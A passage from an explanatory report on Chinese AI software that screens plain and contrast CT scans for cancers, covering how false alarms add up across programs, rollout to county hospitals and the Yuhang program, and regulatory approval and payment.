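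The other programs each look for one type of disease. RADAR (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which DAMO Academy and its partners published in Science in September 2026, covers 146 findings in 18 organs and other structures of the abdomen. The researchers trained it on more than 400,000 contrast CTs and the radiologists' reports on them, so nobody had to outline tumors by hand. The network learned to match the image of each organ with the sentences describing it. To check for a condition, it compares the image with one text describing the condition as present and another describing it as absent.

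With RADAR's help, 26 radiologists improved their sensitivity by about 10%. 夏 reports that RADAR is not yet suitable for screening large numbers of people without symptoms, because it needs contrast CT. Zhang Ling told her that he sees the two kinds of model as complementary, with general models providing breadth and single-disease models providing accuracy.

An outside test shows that a model this broad can mistake malignant tumors for harmless ones. Yamagishi, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalist CT Foundation Models for Liver Tumor Differentiation*, gave RADAR contrast CTs of 517 patients with known liver tumors and counted whichever of four tumor types it scored highest as its answer. It was right for 54% of patients. Of the 421 with a malignant tumor, it labeled 129 (31%) as having a hemangioma, a harmless growth that doctors usually leave alone.

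This was a somewhat unfair test of RADAR, which scores each finding separately and wasn't designed to choose among them. Yamagishi and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on RADAR's internal measurements from all four phases of the scan (one before the dye and three after), without changing the network itself. Accuracy rose to 80%, and the classifier labeled only five malignant tumors harmless. RADAR's internal measurements had evidently captured the differences between the tumors, but its standard scores reflected them poorly.

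On images taken before the dye was injected, RADAR's standard scores were right for 42% of patients, no better than answering "metastasis" every time. A simple classifier trained on the same plain images chose correctly among five types 61% of the time, compared with 65% on the best contrast images. Plain CT of the liver, like that of the pancreas, seems to contain more information than people can see. But the classifier may have used clues other than the tumor itself, since two-thirds of the patients with the most common primary liver cancer also had cirrhosis.

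### How false alarms add up

A person whose scan goes through several programs can get a false alarm from any of them. If the programs make their mistakes independently, the share of healthy people who get at least one is:

share flagged = 1 − (specificity₁ × specificity₂ × … × specificityₙ)

If their errors are independent, five detectors with a specificity of 99% each will together wrongly flag 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, of healthy people. That is about 4,900 of every 100,000, compared with 1,000 for a single detector, which Jin Gang already considered too many. The table applies the formula to the published results, using a specificity of 99.9% for PANDA Plus.

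| Programs run on each scan | Healthy people flagged per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Five detectors at 99% | 4,900 |
| Five detectors at 99.9% | 500 |
| PANDA Plus, COCA and EAGLE | 1,100 |
| The same three and GRAPE, at the better regional hospital | 5,900 |
| The same three and GRAPE, at the worse one | 14,800 |

The least specific program accounts for most of the people flagged. Adding GRAPE to the other three at least quintuples the number flagged. To keep the combined false positive rate of five detectors at 1%, each would need a specificity of about 99.8%.

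In practice, the programs' mistakes are probably not fully independent. A blurred scan or a very ill patient may set off several programs at once, which would concentrate the false alarms on fewer people. Five detectors with 99% specificity would wrongly flag 1% of people without cancer if they all made mistakes on the same people, and 5% if no two did.

False positives add up when an AI checks each scan for many findings. *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service for the Simultaneous Assessment* reports that a different AI service, which checks contrast CTs for 16 features, produced 262 false positives in 229 scans, though most of its errors were minor. RADAR checks for 146 findings, so even with a specificity of 99% for each, 77% of healthy people would get at least one false alarm, which is another reason not to use RADAR for screening.

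### The case for one scan and many checks

DAMO Academy decided to combine its programs because the two diseases it had started with, pancreatic cancer and aortic dissection, were rare. Aortic dissection is a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery that doctors often mistake for back or stomach trouble. According to 陈, DAMO's software for plain CT cut the share of dissections that doctors initially missed from 48.8% to 4.8%. But few people would have a scan just to check for either disease, and few hospitals would install and staff a system that might find one case in thousands of scans. A check for several serious diseases at once is easier to justify.

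Suppose five cancers each affect 13 people in 100,000, and a hospital has a detector for each with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. For every 100,000 people scanned, one detector would find about 12 cancers and produce about 1,000 false alarms, while all five would find about 59 cancers and produce about 5,000 false alarms. About 1.2% of alerts would be correct in both cases, so combining detectors doesn't make an alert more trustworthy. It would, however, spread the fixed costs, such as connecting the software to the hospital's computers and setting up a team to call patients, over five times as many cancers.

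Using existing scans also avoids the cost of scanning healthy people, an old objection to looking for many cancers at once. *Epidemiology and screening for renal cancer* describes a study by Ishikawa and colleagues, who gave abdominal CTs to 4,543 healthy people aged 40 and over. Only 0.1% had a cancer in a solid organ, and the researchers concluded that such screening was unlikely to be worth the cost. China already performs more than 100 million plain CTs a year, by 陈's count, so a very large number of people could be checked without anyone paying for new scans.

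陈 also cites an estimate that conventional tests for the seven deadliest cancers cost at least 3,000 yuan, compared with about 200 for a plain CT. This comparison overstates CT's advantage, because CT is not a substitute for tests such as colonoscopy and the 200 yuan does not include follow-up. *Epidemiology and screening for renal cancer* reports that when doctors use CT to screen the colon, they notice something outside it in 40% to 70% of people. Between 5% and 35% of these findings need more tests, but only 3% need treatment.

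A single gastroscopy can follow up suspicious findings in both the esophagus and the stomach. Software could also estimate a person's overall cancer risk. ShanghaiTech University's *Professor Xuejun Qian's Team at the School of Biomedical Engineering* (2026) describes OMAFound, a single model for breast and lung cancer on plain CT that estimates a risk for each organ and another for the individual. A hospital could use such an overall estimate to decide whom to call first.

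A hospital also does not have to run every program on every patient. On the published figures, COCA would be a good addition to PANDA Plus, because it screens for a more common cancer and adds only 200 to 500 false alarms per 100,000 people. GRAPE adds at least 4,900, so for now it would be better to use it only for people already at high risk of stomach cancer.

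## Use in county hospitals and community clinics

According to Xinhua, PANDA has reached "remote county facilities" in four provinces: Zhejiang on the wealthy east coast, Hunan in the center, Shanxi in the north and mountainous Yunnan in the southwest. Xinhua does not name the facilities or say how many scans PANDA has checked there. Xinhua also calls them "clinics," but the software needs a CT scanner, which village clinics do not have, so most are probably county hospitals that serve the surrounding towns and villages.

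### Trial sites and routine use

At least two of the rural sites are using PANDA for research. Wang mentions a test at a clinic in rural Yunnan. Jin Gang's trial, which includes Jiaxing Second Hospital, also lists Jingning County Hospital, in the hills of southern Zhejiang. (The entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva counts five regional centers but names only four.)

In Jin's trial, two radiologists independently review every alert. Patients whose scans they find highly suspicious have blood tests and more detailed imaging, and doctors follow up for at least a year with those who turn out not to have the disease. The researchers will report the share of people scanned who were called back and the share of alerts that led to a confirmed cancer or high-risk precursor. Separate figures for Jingning would show how well the software works in a county hospital, though a small hospital may struggle to provide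 two radiologists for each alert.

| Place | Type of site | How it uses the software |
|---|---|---|
| Ningbo | University hospital | Clinical trial |
| Jiaxing | City hospital | Jin's trial |
| Jingning, Zhejiang | County hospital | Jin's trial |
| Rural Yunnan | Clinic | Test |
| Hunan and Shanxi | County facilities | Not reported |
| Meinian | Commercial checkup chain | In use |
| Yuhang, Hangzhou | Community health centers and other clinics | District program since May 2026 |

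The entry for Meinian comes from 陈. In April 2025, Xinmei Shen described PANDA's use across China as "trials" in *Alibaba's AI cancer detection tool clears FDA hurdle for faster approval process*. Much of the spread Xinhua describes is therefore research, and routine use seems most established at checkup centers and in Yuhang.

In Xinhua's most detailed example of rural AI, a program made by the Chinese company iFLYTEK warned a doctor at a township health center in Boye county, Hebei, that a prescription was unsafe and suggested an alternative. The example did not involve tumors. More than 250,000 primary care doctors use the iFLYTEK program. That figure appears a few paragraphs after the passage on PANDA's county sites, but it does not measure how widely PANDA is used.

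### How Chinese care is tiered

China has organized its health service in three tiers since 2015. Community health centers and village clinics are meant to treat common illnesses (Liao, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Integrated Implementation Strategies to Promote the Use of AI-Assisted Diagnostic Software*). Secondary hospitals, which include most county hospitals, take moderately complex cases and send the hardest ones to tertiary hospitals, the large institutions where specialists work.

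Many patients go straight to a tertiary hospital because they expect better care there. Lower-tier hospitals and clinics are short of skilled staff and equipment, and most community health centers cannot do enough imaging to make use of diagnostic AI. Hospitals with money and good computer systems have been the main adopters, so the software is concentrated in places that already have specialists.

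A shortage of radiologists limits how many scans a hospital can read. Hou Dailun, who heads medical imaging at Beijing Chest Hospital, used to need more than 20 minutes to go through the 300 to 600 slices of one lung CT, he told China Daily (*AI takes on rising role in healthcare*, 2025). At that speed, one radiologist could read at most 24 scans in an eight-hour day. Hou's department now reads about 600 a day with the help of software that looks for lung nodules. He thinks hospitals in poorer regions could use AI for a quick first reading, but says a doctor must still check and sign every report.

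Many counties already send their scans elsewhere to be read. County-level remote imaging services had handled more than 68 million cases by May 2025, according to China Daily's *China speeds up use of AI in healthcare* (2026). If PANDA ran at the center that receives the scans, county hospitals would not need their own copy of the software or a radiologist to review its alerts.

The scan itself is fairly cheap, typically about 200 yuan and under 500 in Shanghai and Zhejiang, according to 夏.

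### The 2025 national guideline

In November 2025 the National Health Commission and four other government departments published a guideline on AI in health care. One of its goals is that by 2030 most hospitals at the secondary level and above will have AI that helps interpret scans. This goal covers most county hospitals but not community health centers or village clinics.

For primary care, the guideline calls for AI that helps doctors diagnose and treat common diseases, check prescriptions and manage follow-up, and it promotes AI for managing chronic illness. iFLYTEK's prescription checker fits this description better than PANDA, since pancreatic cancer is rare and a primary care doctor cannot confirm it. PANDA could help a county hospital meet the 2030 goal for hospitals, but the hospital could also meet that goal with software for lung nodules or broken bones.

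### Why the software might help most where specialists are few

A county hospital may have only a few general radiologists, who rarely see the subtle pancreatic tumors that doctors at a specialist center can recognize. PANDA helped non-specialists most in the reader study, and Simeone sees it as a backstop where specialists are scarce. Both suggest that the software would add more in county hospitals than in specialist centers. Liao and colleagues note that studies of other diagnostic AI have had conflicting results on whether it makes senior doctors more accurate at all.

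Wang Qifeng, a cancer doctor at Sichuan Cancer Hospital who often visits county hospitals, has met patients with esophageal cancer who could no longer swallow food and were past curing. One of them had had a chest CT two years earlier, during a hospital stay for pneumonia. The scan showed that the wall of the esophagus was already thicker than normal, but the radiologist had looked only at the lungs. Wang already knew the diagnosis when he reviewed the scan, which made the thickening easier to notice, but a program that checked the esophagus on every chest scan might have flagged it in time.

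The shortage of specialists in county hospitals makes alerts useful but also harder to check. In Ningbo, a team led by a pancreatic surgeon dismissed about 1,100 of 1,400 alerts. A less experienced county radiologist might hesitate to dismiss so many, and the hospital would then have to call back more patients for each cancer it found.

At the rates in Ningbo's January totals, a county hospital that performs 20,000 plain CTs a year would get about 155 alerts and find two or three pancreatic cancers. A radiologist there could review three alerts a week for months without finding a cancer, and might well start to ignore the alerts.

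If the software helps more in places without specialists, it should find more missed cancers per 100,000 people in county hospitals than in city hospitals. The closest published figure comes from ITU's *AI for Good Innovate for Impact*, a collection of AI projects from the United Nations telecommunications agency. It reports that PANDA screened over 100,000 people in several pilot studies and found 16 ductal adenocarcinomas that standard care had at first missed. Only four were early-stage. ITU does not separate the results by hospital, so they cannot be used to compare counties with cities.

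### Older scanners and lower doses

A CT detector counts the X-rays that pass through the body, and the count varies at random from one measurement to the next. The fewer X-rays there are, the more this variation matters:

noise ∝ 1 ÷ √dose

An image taken at a quarter of the usual dose is about twice as grainy, which makes the low-dose scans common at checkup centers harder for PANDA to analyze.

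The team behind EAGLE, the esophagus program, also had few low-dose scans of cancer patients to train on, because hospitals switch to a normal dose once they suspect a tumor. The team therefore built a "virtual CT machine" that turns normal-dose scans into simulated low-dose ones. 申 reports that the resulting version had a sensitivity of 88.4%, compared with nearly 90% at the normal dose. Among 10,959 people without symptoms, its specificity was 99.94%, or about seven false alarms.

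This is good evidence that training can make up for a lower dose, at least for the esophagus. But an old scanner in a poor county may have other faults, such as thick slices, and simulating a lower dose does not prepare a program for those.

### Testing at large hospitals

According to 陈, DAMO Academy repeatedly tested PANDA on data from different hospitals, scanners and groups of patients, and added data or adjusted the program wherever it did badly. But the main published tests come from ten centers, largely big hospitals with experienced staff. BiotechHunter lists only one site for the planned million-person trial of PANDA Plus, a university hospital in Hangzhou, so that trial would also have shown little about county hospitals. GRAPE, the stomach program, produced many more false alarms at one regional hospital than in its developers' own test, so results from a large center may not hold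 elsewhere.

A county hospital that does 20,000 scans a year could get a fair estimate of the software's false-alarm rate on its own within months, because nearly everyone scanned is free of pancreatic cancer. Sensitivity is much harder to measure. At 13 cancers per 100,000 scans, the hospital would need almost 40 years to see 100 cases. Counties would have to pool their results and track down the patients whose tumors the software missed.

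### Far from endoscopists and surgeons

An alert in a county hospital is useful only if the patient can get the necessary follow-up tests and treatment. For esophageal cancer, the test is an endoscopy. 申 reports that the areas where the disease is most common often have the fewest doctors who can perform one, and that each doctor takes three to five years to train. China does about 30 million upper endoscopies a year, while more than 100 million people are at high enough risk to need screening for this cancer.

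Software could help by choosing which patients get an endoscopy first. In a simulated screening program in Suining, a city in Sichuan, doctors would have needed 59 endoscopies to find one malignant lesion without EAGLE and 19 with it. However, the researchers had added three past cancer cases to the group, so the reduction in a real program could differ.

In a prospective hospital study, EAGLE flagged 90 patients, 42 of whom were not already in care for the problem. A panel of specialists advised 16 of the 42 to have an endoscopy, but only three did. One of the three had esophageal cancer. Patients who live hours from the nearest endoscopist have even more reason to put off the test.

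Better organization can help. Liao and colleagues spent three months testing a referral system between a 211-bed secondary hospital in Beijing and a tertiary hospital. Software checked 1,105 chest CTs for lung nodules at the smaller hospital, which sent suspicious cases and their images to the larger one. Of 25 patients who qualified for referral, 22 went. This is far higher than the return rate of under 10% in Jiaxing, although both hospitals were in the capital and 25 is a small number. However, only 28% of referrals had complete records, and doctors at the smaller hospital made little use of the diagnoses they received.

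Some patients can be treated close to home. In Wuyi, a county in central Zhejiang, a man surnamed Wang learned from a different AI program that a nodule in his liver was probably an early cancer. Specialists in Hangzhou discussed his case remotely, and he had the operation in Wuyi. Laboratory tests confirmed the cancer. *基层患者用上院士智能体* (金晶, 李文芳 and 张冰清, 2026) describes his case and notes that the county hospital is a branch of a large Hangzhou hospital. Most counties have no such partner, and removing part of the pancreas is among the hardest abdominal operations. So many patients whom PANDA flags would have to travel for surgery even if a local hospital could confirm the tumor.

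County hospitals generally cannot afford the powerful servers that medical AI needs, and weak computers have already caused trouble in Ningbo. The Wuyi project also addresses this problem by having doctors send the data over a secure health network to servers in Hangzhou. The hospital pays for the processing it uses.

### The Yuhang program

The largest published results from community clinics come from Yuhang, a district of Hangzhou. The district's health bureau and DAMO Academy set up a platform that checks non-contrast CT scans for pancreatic, stomach, liver and other cancers. It marks suspicious scans within two minutes, and a doctor then reviews them. Hangzhou Daily reports the platform's totals from May to October 2026.

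| | Number | Share of scans |
|---|---|---|
| Scans checked | 145,900 | |
| High-risk alerts | About 3,400 | 2.3% (1 in 43) |
| Medium-risk alerts | About 10,500 | 7.2% (1 in 14) |
| Confirmed cancers and other critical illnesses | 130 | 0.09% (1 in 1,122) |

The platform flagged 9.5% of all scans, about 12 times the rate in Ningbo, where the software looked only for pancreatic disease. One in 107 alerts had led to a confirmed serious illness. If all 130 patients with confirmed illnesses were in the high-risk group, the rate for that group would be one in 26. Both rates may rise, since some patients flagged in September or October were probably still waiting for tests.

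The 9.5% alert rate is within the range of 5.9% to 14.8% that PANDA Plus, COCA, EAGLE and GRAPE together would produce among healthy people. The platform's alerts, about 80 to 95 a day, create a lot of work for Yuhang's doctors, who receive as many in two to three weeks as Ningbo's did in more than a year.

The 130 confirmed illnesses are hard to interpret because Hangzhou Daily does not say how many were cancers, how many were early, or how many doctors would have found anyway. China's national totals imply about 49 new cases of stomach, esophageal and pancreatic cancer per 100,000 people each year. Yuhang's 130 cases come to 89 per 100,000 scans, but they include other diseases, and people who have CT scans are older and sicker than average. Ordinary care might therefore have found just as many over time.

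One of the patients, a 66-year-old man surnamed Li, went to the community health center in Liangzhu, Yuhang, for a seniors' checkup. A high-risk warning appeared beside his scan almost as soon as it was finished. The center referred him to the district hospital, which diagnosed early stomach cancer, and he soon had surgery. He told Hangzhou Daily that he had had no symptoms.

Li's case followed the district's planned route. Community centers do the scan, district hospitals make the diagnosis, city or provincial hospitals take patients who need more specialized care, and family doctors follow up. Because the warning can appear while the patient is still in the building, staff may not need to persuade a stranger by phone days later. Hangzhou Daily does not report how many flagged patients completed the route.

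A poor county would find this hard to copy. Yuhang is one of the richest districts in Zhejiang, and Alibaba has its headquarters there, so the engineers who built the software are nearby when something goes wrong. Li's community center has a CT scanner, while most in China lack adequate imaging. Hangzhou's leading hospitals are a short trip away. In a mountain county in Yunnan, a patient with the same alert might have to travel for a day to reach a city hospital, where public insurance often covers a smaller share of the bill than it does at home.

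The district hopes other places will adopt its approach, and the central government has included the project in its first group of national showcase applications. A trial in a few poor counties would show more about whether the approach can spread than more scans in Yuhang would, especially if the published results included how many patients completed each step.

### What the US "breakthrough" status means

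In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) named PANDA a "breakthrough device." 环球网 reports that the breakthrough program, which the FDA started in 2016, speeds up the review of new technology aimed at serious diseases. To qualify, a company has to show a reasonable expectation that its device will diagnose or treat such a disease more effectively, but it does not have to prove that the device works. The company still needs the FDA's authorization before selling the device in the United States.

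Targeted Oncology's *AI Tool Earns FDA Breakthrough Device Designation in Pancreatic Cancer* (2025) incorrectly calls the designation "the approval." Xinhua writes that the designation puts PANDA on a fast track to clinical use worldwide, but the FDA has authority only in the United States. The designation does not authorize county hospitals in China to use the software.

### Whether China has approved PANDA

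China's regulator, the National Medical Products Administration, certifies AI products of this kind as class III, the category for the highest-risk devices. It had approved more than 110 class III software products based on deep learning by October 2025, according to Economic Information Daily's *多款产品获市场准入 AI医疗器械商业化提速* (2026). The newspaper's survey of companies that gained certificates in the first half of 2026 does not mention PANDA.

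In November 2026 DoNews reported, in *西门子医疗与达摩院合作推进AI多病种早筛*, that DAMO Academy's technology had entered China's "green channel" for innovative medical devices. The report is weak evidence because it is short and carries a notice saying AI wrote it. Even if it is correct, the green channel is a route to review, and the regulator can still reject the device. The National Medical Products Administration (2025), in *优化全生命周期监管支持高端医疗器械创新发展有关举措的公告*, describes special review for devices that are the first of their kind in China, lead the world and have clear clinical value.

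PANDA therefore does not appear to have Chinese approval yet, which would help explain why so many hospitals use it in trials. Approval also matters for its spread to counties. The head of one medical AI company told Economic Information Daily that only fully certified products will have an advantage in everyday hospital use.

### Who pays

Patients and their insurers pay for the CT scan. *Alibaba Academy's Cancer Detector* (Chen Yangyuan, 2025) reports that hospitals and checkup centers were using PANDA on a non-profit basis as of April 2025. DAMO Academy presumably pays much of the cost of the software, while hospitals provide the staff who review alerts and call patients.

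This arrangement may not last once the software is a commercial product. In November 2024 the National Healthcare Security Administration, which runs public health insurance, added AI-assisted diagnosis to its guide to medical prices, including an entry for radiology. But it told hospitals not to charge twice for the same examination, so a hospital that buys the software cannot add a fee to the patient's bill. The hospital has to cover the cost through savings, for example by having radiologists read scans faster. PANDA is unlikely to save them time, since it gives them an extra organ to check.

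The software could also come with the scanner. DoNews reports that DAMO Academy and the German manufacturer Siemens Healthineers agreed in November 2026 to build the cancer programs into Siemens imaging equipment. This would first benefit hospitals that buy new machines, not poor counties that keep their old scanners for another ten years.

A per-scan fee, like the one in Wuyi, would spare small hospitals a large purchase, but the cost per illness found would depend heavily on how many diseases the software covers. At a hypothetical price of 5 yuan a scan, PANDA alone would cost about 37,500 yuan for each pancreatic cancer found, based on the detection rate in Ningbo's January totals, while a platform covering several diseases would cost about 5,600 yuan for each serious illness found at Yuhang's rate. Neither amount includes follow-up tests, which may be harder for a poor county to pay for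 than the software.
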